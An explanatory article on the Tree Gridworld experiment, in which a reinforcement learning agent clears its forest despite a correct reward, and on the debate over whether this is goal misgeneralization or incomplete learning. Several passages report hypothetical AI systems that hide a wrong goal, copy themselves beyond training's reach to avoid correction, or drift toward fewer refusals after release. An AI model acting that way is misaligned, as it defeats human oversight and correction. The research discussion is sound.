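# Tree Gridworld: an agent that cuts down its forest despite a correct reward

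## The gridworld, the agent and what happened to the trees

Tree Gridworld is a small computer experiment in which a learning agent earns one point for each tree it chops. The agent first learned to chop so fast that it cut down nearly every tree, and then went a long time with almost no reward. Much later, it learned to leave enough trees standing for the forest to regrow.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The title refers to a trained system competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations, although the feedback it learned from was correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with specification gaming, where a system exploits a poorly chosen reward. One point per tree is not a poor choice here, since an agent that spares enough trees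 collects more points in the long run than one that fells them all. Critics can accept this and still argue that the agent had not yet learned how its world works.

### Learning with and without resets

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program improves through trial and error. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard setup, in which an agent interacts with an environment in a series of steps. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, and a rule called the policy turns the observation into an action. The environment then changes in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to learn from the rewards that follow the actions it tries.

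Most training of this kind runs in episodes. The agent plays for a while, the episode ends, and the environment resets to a starting state. In a continuing task, the environment never resets, and Murphy measures success by the average reward per step. Tree Gridworld is a continuing task in which the agent also never stops learning, and it has no separate test phase. Shah's team call this setting never-ending, or online and reset-free.

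Removing the resets makes learning harder. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran four standard algorithms on five simulated robot tasks without resets. On three of the five, none of the algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Results were significantly better overall when the researchers added a small random chance of a reset at each step. They found that resets keep the agent within a small part of the situations it could reach, and take it out of bad situations that it doesn't explore enough to escape. In one run, a simulated humanoid that should have learned to stand up stayed for a long time in a small region of poor postures.

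A grid without trees is one such bad situation. If the trees experiment had run in short episodes, each episode would have started with ten new trees, and the harm from clearing the forest would have ended with the episode. In the never-ending version, the agent has to continue with whatever trees are left.

The same feature produces a distribution shift, which is a change in the situations a system meets compared with those it learned from. The agent causes this shift itself, because once it chops well, it turns a full forest into a sparse one. Such shifts usually come from outside, for instance when engineers train a system on one set of inputs and then use it on another. Because there is no test phase here, Shah's team count everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as its training data, and whatever it meets next can differ from that data.

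### The grid and its respawn rate

The world is a 10 × 10 grid that starts with the agent and ten trees. The agent sees the whole grid at every step, but it cannot see the rule that determines how trees come back.

New trees appear on random empty cells whenever fewer than ten are standing. The chance per step that one appears, the respawn rate, depends on how many trees are left:

r = max(r_min, r_max · log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

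Here n is the current number of trees and n_max is the maximum, 10. The values of r_max and r_min are 0.3 and 10⁻⁶. The logarithm makes the rate climb quickly over the first few trees and slowly after that. With no trees, the logarithmic term is zero and the rate is at its floor, r_min.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |
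| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 steps |
| 6 | 0.243 | 4.1 steps |
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |

Over any long period the agent cannot chop more trees than appear, so the middle column also gives the maximum rate at which it can keep chopping. An agent that keeps the forest at nine trees can chop about 0.29 trees per step, and one that keeps it at a single tree can chop 0.087, roughly a third as much. Going from one tree to none cuts the rate much further, by a factor of more than 80,000.

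If the agent leaves a single tree alone, it grows back into a full forest of ten in about 49 steps on average (the sum of the waits from one tree to nine). A bare grid takes a million steps just to grow its first tree. Felling the last tree therefore sets the forest back far more than felling any other, but it earns the same one point.

Even a moderately skilled agent can cut down trees faster than the forest replaces them. A forest of six or seven trees can keep up with an agent that cuts one tree every four steps, or 0.25 per step. Cutting one every three steps, or 0.33 per step, is more than the forest can replace at any size. With ten trees scattered over a hundred cells, the nearest is typically only about two steps away, if the agent moves one cell at a time, so a competent agent easily exceeds the limit while trees are plentiful.

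As the forest thins, the agent walks farther between trees and cuts them down less often, but this does not reliably save the last tree. Two random cells on the grid are between six and seven steps apart on average. At a respawn rate of 0.087, more likely than not, no second tree appears in that many steps. An agent that always heads for the nearest tree will therefore eventually empty the grid.

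### The learner

Shah's team trained the agent with V-MPO, an algorithm that Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *V-MPO*, developed at DeepMind and tried on video games and simulated bodies. It repeats a short cycle:

1. A fixed copy of the current policy acts for a while and records what happens.
2. A value function, learned alongside the policy, estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor below 1 for each step of delay.
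3. For each action, the algorithm compares the reward that followed (plus the estimated value of where the agent ended up) with the estimate made beforehand. The difference is the action's advantage.
4. The algorithm keeps the half of the recorded actions with the highest advantages and shifts the policy towards them, most strongly towards the best. A limit on each update stops the policy from changing too much at once.

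Chopping a tree in a full forest gives an immediate reward, so the agent learns to do it early. The benefit of sparing a tree reaches the policy only through later rewards and through the value function, which has to assign a higher value to a grid with one tree than to a grid with none. The value function can learn this difference only from experience of nearly empty grids, which the agent doesn't have at first.

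The policy is a small neural network that begins with a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns and has two layers of 16 channels each. One policy controlled 256 copies of the world at once, and each copy was updated to the latest version every 128 steps. This speeds up data collection, but it also means that the same mistake can affect all the copies in the same period. If all 256 grids are bare, a new tree appears somewhere among them about once in 3,900 steps. Until then, every action in every copy earns nothing, so the algorithm can't use the rewards to learn which actions are better.

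### Measuring the urge to chop

Reward alone is a poor guide to what the policy is doing, because a low reward can mean that the agent is clumsy, that it is holding back, or that no trees are left. Shah's team therefore defined a second measure, affinity, for how readily a policy chops at a given number of standing trees.

To compute it for n trees, they place n trees at random, let the policy run for 200 steps and count the reward. They compare the result with two reference policies, one that acts at random and one that is greedy and always goes for trees:

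affinity = (R_policy − R_random) / (R_greedy − R_random)

As an invented example, suppose that with five trees on the grid, the random policy collects 10 points in 200 steps, the greedy policy 60 and the agent 50. The agent's affinity at five trees is then (50 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.8. A random policy scores about 0, and one that always chops scores about 1. A policy that avoids trees can score below 0. The authors ran each policy they examined 100 times at every tree count from one to ten and plotted the results as a heat map, which shows whether an agent treats a sparse forest differently from a dense one.

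Affinity is measured in a modified world where, during those 200 steps, every felled tree respawns immediately. The number of trees stays at n, so each count gets a separate reading. But respawning also removes the reason for restraint, which makes the greedy policy the best one in the modified world. Affinity therefore records how a policy acts when it sees n trees, not whether the policy is good for the real forest. The authors point out another mismatch. In the real run the agent cuts the nearest trees first, so the remaining trees tend to be further away than randomly placed ones would be. They still regard affinity as a useful proxy, and it seems good enough for roughly distinguishing eager chopping from restraint.

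### From A to D

The authors mark four points, A to D, on their plot of the run.

At point A the agent has learned almost nothing. It wanders around and occasionally cuts down a tree, and its affinity is near 0. New trees easily replace the few it cuts down, so the grid stays close to its full ten trees.

Then the agent becomes good at chopping. Its affinity rises towards 1 and, with trees all around, chopping faster brings more reward. Reward reaches its first peak just before point B. Shah's team say that at this peak the agent has the wrong goal, to chop trees as fast as possible, when the intended goal was to chop them sustainably. The peak cannot last because the agent is using up the original stock of trees, and by the table above no policy can sustain a harvest of more than about 0.29 trees per step.

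By point C hardly any trees are left. Reward stays very low for a long time, while a greedy policy keeps cutting down the few trees that do appear. With a floor of one in a million, the collapse is long, but it does end, because a tree occasionally grows on a bare grid. If the agent happens to be slow to reach it, a second and a third may follow. The algorithm can finally learn from such episodes that leaving a few trees standing leads to more reward than leaving none.

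At point D the agent has learned to chop sustainably. It still chops readily when trees are plentiful, but has less affinity for chopping when they are scarce. The forest and the reward have both recovered, and the reward rule is the same as it was at A. Shah's team plot these changes but give no table of values, so the order of events is more certain than any exact tree count at B or C.

They also ran a harsher version with r_min set to zero, where the formula implies that no tree can ever appear on a bare grid. The agent cut down every tree and never recovered, because no reward could then arrive to correct its policy. Wan and colleagues explain that when an agent can enter a poor state with no exit, no learning method can guarantee the quality of the policy it ends up with. Their example is a simulated one-legged robot that cannot get up once it has fallen. A cautious learner might still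 avoid such a state through luck or prior knowledge, but it could not discover the state by trial and error without entering it.

The two versions differ only when the grid is empty, and then by a one-in-a-million chance per step. Before the last tree falls, an agent cannot tell them apart. The recovery at D therefore depends at least as much on a favorable detail of the environment as on the learner.

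### What the authors recorded, and how the example arose

The plot shows a single run, which the authors picked at random to keep the explanation simple. They report the same pattern in runs with other seeds (the random numbers that fix a run's starting conditions), but don't say how many. For Monster Gridworld, another example in the same paper, they trained ten seeds for each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and tested each of the remaining eight on 100 episodes. They mention the harsher version of the trees experiment in one sentence, without a plot.

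The 256 copies of the world do not make up for this, because they share one policy and one history of updates and so are not independent runs. The error bands around the reward curve can show how much reward varied within that history, but not how much the timing of the collapse or the recovery would vary between training runs. The only evidence on that is the authors' statement that other seeds behaved alike.

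Checking the experiment independently takes a lot of work. The paper's companion website, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, has videos of three other examples but none of the tree gridworld. Amy Andrews, who set out to rebuild the environment in *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), confirmed with the authors that there is no public code or images for it.

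On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Maximilian Kaufmann asked how hard the paper's examples had been to find and whether the results had taken much coaxing. Shah explained from memory how the tree example came about, and warned that some details were probably wrong.

Tree Gridworld began as a version of Monster Gridworld, in which an agent gathers apples for reward while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in short episodes, where monsters are always present, keep collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters are gone. The team wanted to show the same kind of failure in never-ending learning, but they could not find an algorithm that worked there. Typically the agent did not even learn to collect shields. After "quite a while", they realized they could drop the shields and still show a similar problem. The agent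 finally began to learn in this simpler world, and after some tweaking of hyperparameters, the settings that experimenters choose by hand, the team got the example working fairly quickly. Shah does not say whether they tweaked the respawn rates or only the learner.

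## The case for calling it goal misgeneralization

Shah's team say that the agent had the wrong goal when its reward first peaked. Whether they are right depends partly on their fairly modest definition of a goal as a task that the agent's behavior already accomplishes.

### A definition based on behavior

*Goal Misgeneralization* first explains how misgeneralization of any kind can arise. Training selects one setting of a network's parameters because it scores well on the training data. Many other settings might have scored just as well, and some would behave differently in situations the training data left out. Which setting training finds depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others.

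To pick out the cases that involve a goal, the paper first defines a capability. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with training it from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or a small amount of extra training. The paper calls this definition provisional.

A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without further tuning. Goals consistent with its behavior in training are called training goals, and those consistent with its behavior in the new setting are called test goals. Several goals can be consistent with the same behavior. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal instead.

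This definition of a goal draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. It does not require the network to represent a goal internally or to want anything, so an observer can decide whether the tree agent had the goal of chopping fast by watching how it chops.

The capability requirement excludes systems that simply break. In another of the paper's examples, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is only a loss of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner competently around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. This counts as goal misgeneralization,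 and it did more harm. The agent scored well below zero, while an agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

An earlier definition, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, required only that an agent act in a goal-directed way and fail to get high reward. Shah's team added the capability requirement so that an agent unable to do the intended task would not count.

They also set three conditions for their examples:

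- The model behaves well in training and then badly in the new setting, before any further training.
- It visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
- There is some non-trivial task on which it gets a near-optimal score there, so that an observer can attribute that task to it as a goal.

### How the trees fit

"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" counts all past experience as training data and divides the run at the first peak. Until then, the agent had been too clumsy to do the forest much harm, and chopping faster had always brought more reward.

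The agent could have been following a rule to chop whenever there is a tree, or a rule to chop only when at least seven trees are standing. The second is roughly what it does at the end of the run, when its affinity is near zero at one to six trees and rises sharply from seven. With nine or ten trees on the grid, both rules lead to the same actions and the same reward, so the agent's early experience gave it almost no reason to prefer one to the other. Many other rules lie between them, such as holding back only at three trees or fewer. The authors call this a spectrum of training goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible.

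As the agent grew more skilled, it thinned the forest until one of these goals required chopping and the other required waiting. At point B, the policy still had a noticeable affinity for trees when only one to three were left. Most of the 256 grids lost all their trees.

The run fairly easily meets the conditions of bad behavior and retained capabilities, because reward fell from its peak to almost nothing while the agent could still find and cut down the trees that did appear. Attributing a goal to the agent is harder. It had a noticeable affinity for chopping when there were one to three trees, but this doesn't clearly show that it was near-optimal at chopping as fast as possible. The paper doesn't present the agent as an extreme case, however. It says that the agent's goal was misgeneralized enough to drive the trees extinct, and the affinity measurements support this weaker claim better.

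The definition also requires that the agent could have pursued the intended goal. For this example, the authors list the capability as chopping trees at a given speed. In their view, an agent that can chop quickly can also chop slowly, so a little tuning should be enough to make its chopping sustainable. They don't report trying this, and critics object that the agent lacked the capability.

### Why the reward is not to blame

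The sustainable chopping that the designers wanted also earns the most reward over the long run, so the agent's deforestation is not specification gaming. When the forest collapsed, the agent lost reward under the same reward function it was trained on.

The case for this label depends on distinguishing three objectives: the one the designers have in mind, the score they write down, and the one that best describes how the system behaves. In specification gaming, the written score departs from what the designers have in mind. In goal misgeneralization, the score is correct, but the behavior departs from it. Researchers often call these two problems outer and inner misalignment. On this view, the early feedback in Tree Gridworld was underspecified, because every point the agent received was correct but the early points fitted more than one goal.

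This distinction is harder to draw in larger systems. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. That looks like a wrong goal learned from correct feedback, but the raters may have rewarded such answers, because OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first during training. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings were noisy, and Shah's team left the case open. Settling it would require knowing how the raters would have scored a polite refusal. In Tree Gridworld, one can work out how restraint would have scored from the respawn formula.

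### A comparison with Monster Gridworld

In Monster Gridworld the agent also causes the distribution shift, but by then it has stopped learning. The world is a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains one point for an apple and loses one for meeting a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the encounter destroys both the shield and the monster. The team trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200-step episodes.

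Monsters are almost always around during the first 25 steps, so it makes sense to concentrate on shields. Concentrating on shields fits both a goal of always preferring shields to apples and the intended goal of preferring them only while monsters are present. The agents trained on 25-step episodes had some evidence about which goal was right, since they received points for eating apples and never for picking up shields. But an agent with the wrong preference could still do well in such short episodes.

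In the longer test, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters by step 25. Those trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. They did turn towards apples to some extent, so the authors place them in the middle of the spectrum. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Their training had included a world without monsters, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as a random agent would. The longer episodes had removed the fault by giving the agents more varied experience.

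*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes this pattern formally by dividing the versions of an environment into those that distinguish a true goal from a proxy for it and those that do not. Goal misgeneralization is a particular risk when training almost never includes the distinguishing versions, and a particular concern when deployment consists almost entirely of them.

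In both gridworlds, early training includes very few situations that would distinguish the goals. Designers can add such situations to Monster Gridworld by lengthening the episodes. In the never-ending trees experiment, nobody resets the grid to a sparse forest, so the agent experiences one only by cutting the forest down.

### Continued learning as a safeguard

Shah's team use the tree example to show that goal misgeneralization can be a problem even for systems that keep learning once they are in use. Such a system could correct a wrong goal when the goal began to do harm, but the example illustrates why this is not enough.

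Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had already made the argument in general terms. A system that learns online updates as it acts. When it acts after n steps, it relies on what it learned during those steps, just like a system trained for n steps and then deployed, so it is no less likely to have learned a wrong goal. Hubinger considers online learning more dangerous because developers usually seal off a training environment from the outside world, but do not usually do this for a system that learns in use.

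The online learner will receive further corrections after step n, but Hubinger argues that people can always try to correct a misbehaving system, however it was trained. Further learning cannot help with a catastrophe, because an outcome is catastrophic when no later correction can undo it. Hubinger did accept that constant updates might make it harder for a model that hides a wrong goal to act on it. That is not necessarily good news, since a model that misbehaves early, while the damage is repairable, at least gives people a warning.

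This argument holds for irreversible harm, but continued learning could still repair other mistakes. The two versions of the trees experiment show both cases. The agent recovered when trees could regrow on a bare grid, but never did when they could not.

The zero-respawn version illustrates only a small part of what worries Hubinger and Shah's team. They also worry about a system that sabotages attempts to correct it, for instance by copying itself to a server where training cannot reach it. The gridworld agent doesn't deceive anyone or resist correction. It observes only a grid with trees on it, and the damage is permanent because the experimenters set the respawn rate to zero.

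Further training can also leave an early goal in place without any catastrophe. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then trained copies of them on a second object. When tested on pairs of objects, the resulting 108 agents still tended to value features of the first object, even features that the second one lacked. The second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so the old preference had not reduced the agents' reward. The tree agent's habit of chopping everything did greatly reduce its reward, and the habit changed, though only after a long collapse. Brown and Young use the definition from Shah's team, but their evidence comes from their own mazes.

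### Language models that keep learning after release

Language models mostly do not yet learn the way the tree agent does. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, report that released models' parameters typically stay fixed. Agents built on these models more often update stored material, such as memories, tools and written procedures. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026) counts any lasting update during use as continual learning, and describes current models as very weak at it.

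*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that capable models can acquire their own internal goal structures. The paper describes the run correctly, but the run cannot support that claim because Shah's team attributed a goal to the agent from its behavior alone.

Other researchers share the concern but rely on their own experiments. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) let language models solve math problems either with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7 points, or by plain reasoning, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The models could usually solve easy problems without the tool, so using it on them wasted half a point. On hard problems, the tool raised the expected score if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.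 Over five rounds of exposure to easy problems, one model that the researchers had trained to use the tool reduced its use on hard problems from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59% to 45%.

The mechanism is similar to the one in Tree Gridworld, since the models learned a habit where it did no harm and kept it in situations where it did. But the models' experience was stored in their prompts and their parameters did not change, so deleting that history should undo the effect. Han and colleagues do not cite the Tree Gridworld experiment.

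In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues let a coding agent accumulate lessons from ordinary software tasks. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. They also describe a customer-service agent that starts offering refunds nobody asked for, because refunds had coincided with good feedback. This looks more like specification gaming than goal misgeneralization, since the feedback favors something the company doesn't want. An agent's behavior can therefore get worse after release without goal misgeneralization in Shah's sense.

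Safety tests run before release are less informative if a model's behavior can change afterward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from its users. Many users who argue with a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually refuses less, and the test results no longer describe it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) adds that testers would struggle to simulate months of accumulated memories in advance. It also says continual learning could help developers quickly retrain a model when they see it misgeneralize. Neither piece refers to Tree Gridworld.

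In January 2026 the Oxford piece described continual learning at scale as still some way off for the most advanced models. By March, the coding company Cursor was retraining a released model on its users' reactions. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor updates the model's parameters, tests the new version and then releases it. Frequent testing keeps the results up to date, but it can only reveal faults in situations the tests include. For example, the tree agent would have looked excellent if someone had tested it at its first peak on a grid with ten trees.

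## The case for calling it incomplete learning

Critics of the tree example argue that the agent learned to chop before it learned how forests regrow. Little of the published criticism discusses the trees directly, and the clearest example is a single comment in the online discussion of the paper. The rest of the case draws on the general distinction researchers make between capabilities and goals, and on inferences from the experiment's numbers.

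### The agent recovered

The commenter calls the paper's examples capability failures. In Monster Gridworld, the world changes after the agent can no longer learn, so its failure is unsurprising. The tree agent could keep learning, and it ended up doing what its designers wanted. The commenter thinks the agent had to make the mistake once because it was a fairly simple learner, and that a more sophisticated one might have anticipated the problem.

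The word "once" slightly understates what happened. The run had one collapse, but during it most of the 256 grids lost all their trees, and the agent kept cutting down new trees as they appeared.

The recovery also depended on a respawn rate above zero, which mattered only once a grid was bare. Any fault in the agent was already present by then, so a later recovery can't show that there was no fault. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) cite the tree agent for a related reason in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They point out that continued training does not remove distribution shift, because the world and the policy both keep changing. For them, a key question is whether training corrects unwanted behavior before it causes unacceptable harm or becomes hard to correct.

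This is a good answer to the view that the recovery makes the failure harmless, but it doesn't show what kind of failure it was. If trees could not grow back, an agent with a bad goal would destroy the forest for good, and so would an agent whose goal was a lasting supply of wood but that had never encountered a bare grid. The recovery doesn't settle the question either, because further training can change a goal as well as fill a gap in knowledge.

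### A mistake about the forest

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran skillfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. They had learned to play the game but had learned the wrong goal. The paper says that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment behaves, and goals to understanding the reward function.

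By that standard, the tree agent seems to have made the opposite mistake. CoinRun's training levels leave open whether the coin or the end of the level earns the reward. In Tree Gridworld, a felled tree earns one point whether the forest is full or sparse, so the agent had no misleading evidence about the reward. Its evidence about regrowth was misleading, because the respawn rate falls by only about 15% between nine trees and six, and a forest in that range seems to replace its trees at a nearly constant rate. If the rate were constant, cutting down every tree on sight would be an excellent policy, so an agent that wanted as much wood as possible and extrapolated from what it had seen would clear the grid.

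Ngo and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents that plan with two learned models, a transition model that predicts how an action will change the world and a reward model that scores the result. Improving the transition model would normally make the agent more competent. But if the reward model is biased, better predictions can lead to worse outcomes, because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

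Suppose such a planner replaced the tree agent. It knows that each tree is worth one point but believes that trees regrow at a constant rate. If it is given the real respawn formula and plans far enough ahead, it will start to spare trees, so its fault was in its knowledge of the world. Neither paper applies the distinction to the trees in this way, and Ngo and colleagues count the tree agent as a case of goal misgeneralization.

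The wrong goal is also hard to separate from the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes the wrong goal as chopping trees as fast as possible. Over a long period, the fastest way to do that is to chop sustainably, because a nearly full forest supplies the most wood. The two goals conflict only if "as fast as possible" refers to the near future. An agent that clears the grid may be shortsighted or may not have learned about regrowth, and in either case its only goal could still be to fell as many trees as possible. Other goals, such as a bare grid, would also fit the agent's behavior, but that behavior gives little reason to prefer them.

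This argument's weak point is the imaginary planner, which has one component for facts and another for aims. The real agent's algorithm, V-MPO, trains a policy and a value function, and neither is an explicit model of regrowth or of the reward. If the value function rates a bare grid too highly, the error could be about how soon trees will return or how much they will be worth, because the estimate combines both in one number. Shah's team define goals by behavior, so they don't have to divide the network into beliefs and desires.

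A network trained this way might still develop something like separate parts. Ngo and colleagues say it is an important open question how far such networks plan internally. They cite a car-racing experiment in which networks learned to predict the results of actions without being trained to. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the part of a network that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to value a particular location instead. Shah's team do not report looking inside the tree agent for anything similar.

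The two kinds of failure can also share a cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that set their own targets and then judge whether they can reach them. It calls the split between capability and goal failures a sensible description of behavior, but notes that judging a target takes capability, because the agent has to understand how it would get there. An agent with fewer false beliefs about what it can reach will therefore be more competent and choose better targets. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, attributes goal misgeneralization to training on limited data. On this view, incomplete learning causes the wrong goal, so the tree agent could be an example of both.

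That reconciles the two readings, but it risks making the term "goal misgeneralization" too broad. Many learners go through a stage in which they are good at something that brings quick rewards and have not yet discovered something better. If every such stage counted, the term would cover a good deal of ordinary learning.

There is a practical reason to reserve the term for a narrower group of failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* traces the distinction to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who in 2018 separated benign failures, where an agent stops behaving capably, from malign ones, where it capably pursues an unintended objective. Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence can only cause accidents, while an agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations. The tree agent doesn't fit this division neatly. The forest stayed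 nearly full while the agent was clumsy, and the agent destroyed it by becoming skilled at chopping. Even if the agent simply didn't know about regrowth, its failure was dangerous in the way people fear from agents with wrong goals.

### The definition applied to the trees

Shah's team don't count every half-trained agent as a case of goal misgeneralization, because their definition requires the agent to be capable of the intended goal. For Tree Gridworld, they list the capability as "chopping trees at a given speed". Whether that is enough to meet the definition depends on what sustainable chopping involves.

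Suppose an agent cuts exactly one tree every four steps, however many are standing. With seven or more trees, the forest regrows faster than the agent cuts, so it tends to fill up. With six or fewer, it regrows more slowly than the agent cuts, so it shrinks, which slows regrowth further, and the agent will probably clear it. A run of bad luck can reduce a forest of seven or more trees to six or fewer. If the agent instead cuts one tree every ten steps, cutting outpaces regrowth only when a single tree is left. That forest would probably last a very long time, but the agent would collect only about a third of the maximum sustainable harvest.

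An agent can therefore keep the forest alive on a modest harvest just by controlling its speed. To harvest well, it must also adjust its speed to the number of trees. The real agent did this at the end of the run, when it showed little tendency to chop until at least seven trees were standing. It could see the whole grid from the start, but this doesn't show that its network already distinguished six trees from seven at the first peak.

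An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an assistant that learns to book flights by choosing weights for three features: the cost, the number of stops, and whether any flight is at night. Shah's team call what counts as quick tuning a "thorny question" and assume that one may change the weights directly. On that assumption, the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive trip, which only takes different weights, but not the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that. By the same reasoning, the tree agent was capable of restraint if it already tracked how many trees were left and only had to respond differently. If it still had to learn to track them, it lacked the capability by the paper's own standard.

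The only tuning anyone observed was the rest of the run, which was slow. By point C, the agent had stopped chasing trees when only one to three were left, and by point D it also held back with as many as six. Critics can fairly say that this looks like an agent gradually learning how regrowth works, but the delay is weak evidence about whether the agent had the capability. The definition compares tuning with learning the task from scratch, and much of the delay may have come from waiting for trees to appear. Even if the policy was one small adjustment away from restraint, the agent could have waited a long time for the experience that would produce that adjustment.

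The paper's examples are also meant to show near-optimal performance at the unintended goal. The "non-trivial" affinity reported for the last few trees at point B could describe an agent that almost always heads for the last tree, or one that often wanders past it.

An agent can drive the trees extinct without being nearly optimal at chopping fast, so we can't tell from complete deforestation which of these it was. Suppose an inefficient agent takes ten steps to reach the last tree, when a greedy one would typically take six or seven. There is still about a 40% chance that no second tree will have appeared by then, and an agent that keeps taking this risk will eventually empty the grid.

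Timing is also a problem, because the paper's examples are meant to show a model behaving badly in the new situation before any further training. The tree agent never stopped training, and its policy kept changing between the first peak and the deforestation. Its behavior at B is good evidence about the policy at the peak only if the updates in between made little difference. Running a frozen copy of the policy from the peak would show whether they did.

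*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter requirements than earlier work. It represents an agent's beliefs about the world separately from its goal. Under its definition, an agent that misgeneralizes must be robustly capable at the intended goal in training, meaning that it acts optimally in every situation the training covers. In the new situations, it must be robustly capable at a different goal and do very badly at the intended one. According to the paper, the failure is then not just one of capability. The paper also cites a proof that an agent robustly capable in an environment must have learned how that environment works. The tree agent at its first peak had not learned how sparse forests regrow. However, no real network is likely to meet such an ideal standard exactly, so falling short of this standard doesn't by itself rule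 the example out.

Their account of ambiguity is a more serious problem for it. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both. The tree environment would be ambiguous in this sense if episodes were very short, because an agent would do best on either goal by chopping as much as it could. In a world that never resets, a policy's long-run reward depends on all its consequences, and the greedy policy eventually empties the grid. The environment therefore distinguishes the two goals from the start, even though the agent's experience up to the first peak does not. Shah's team treat that experience, not the environment, as the training data. This is a reasonable way to describe never-ending learning, but their case depends heavily on it.

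The definition from Langosco and colleagues is easier to meet. An agent has misgeneralized if it scores badly in the new situation and its path is better explained as the pursuit of some reward than as the output of a fixed rule with no aim. An agent that heads straight for the last tree probably meets this definition, and nobody has to show that it could have done better. However, their paper also describes a misgeneralizing agent as appearing to optimize a reward different from the intended one. The tree agent looks very much as if it is pursuing the intended reward of one point per tree.

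### The word "misgeneralization"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, objects to the term itself in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He imagines two AIs that seem to make people happy during training, for instance by telling jokes and buying flowers. One has a distorted concept of happiness and, once powerful enough, locks people in cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other never cared about happiness, but its mixture of other aims, such as getting energy and memory, happened to produce pleasant behavior until it became more capable.

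Soares argues that these failures need different remedies. The distorted concept has to be corrected, while the AI with mixed aims has to be made to care about one concept in the first place. Calling both misgeneralization hides the difference, and Soares thinks the word fits mixed aims especially badly, since primates that invent condoms never had a concept of genetic fitness to misapply.

Soares argues that an AI could know perfectly well what we mean by happiness and still not care. This is a reply to people who might dismiss the problem as a lack of skill that a smarter AI wouldn't have. Soares doesn't discuss the trees, and the argument is hard to apply to them because there is no sign that the agent knew how slowly a sparse forest regrows and cut down the last tree anyway.

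In the discussion below the post, one commenter objected that the word "misgeneralization" suggests "some natural correct generalization", when the programmer may simply dislike the result. The commenter suggested "malgeneralization" instead, though it might sound as if the AI were malicious. A defender of the term replied that programmers routinely say their software did the wrong thing, meaning wrong by their own specification or plan. Another defender, who credited Steven Byrnes with a similar point, said that only a behavioral goal misgeneralizes, meaning a goal that an observer ascribes to a system in order to predict it. A co-author of the Langosco paper added that the AI with the distorted concept isn't an example of misgeneralization if it still scores well on its training objective. The co-author also called the paper's definition flawed in many ways, but did not know of a better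 one.

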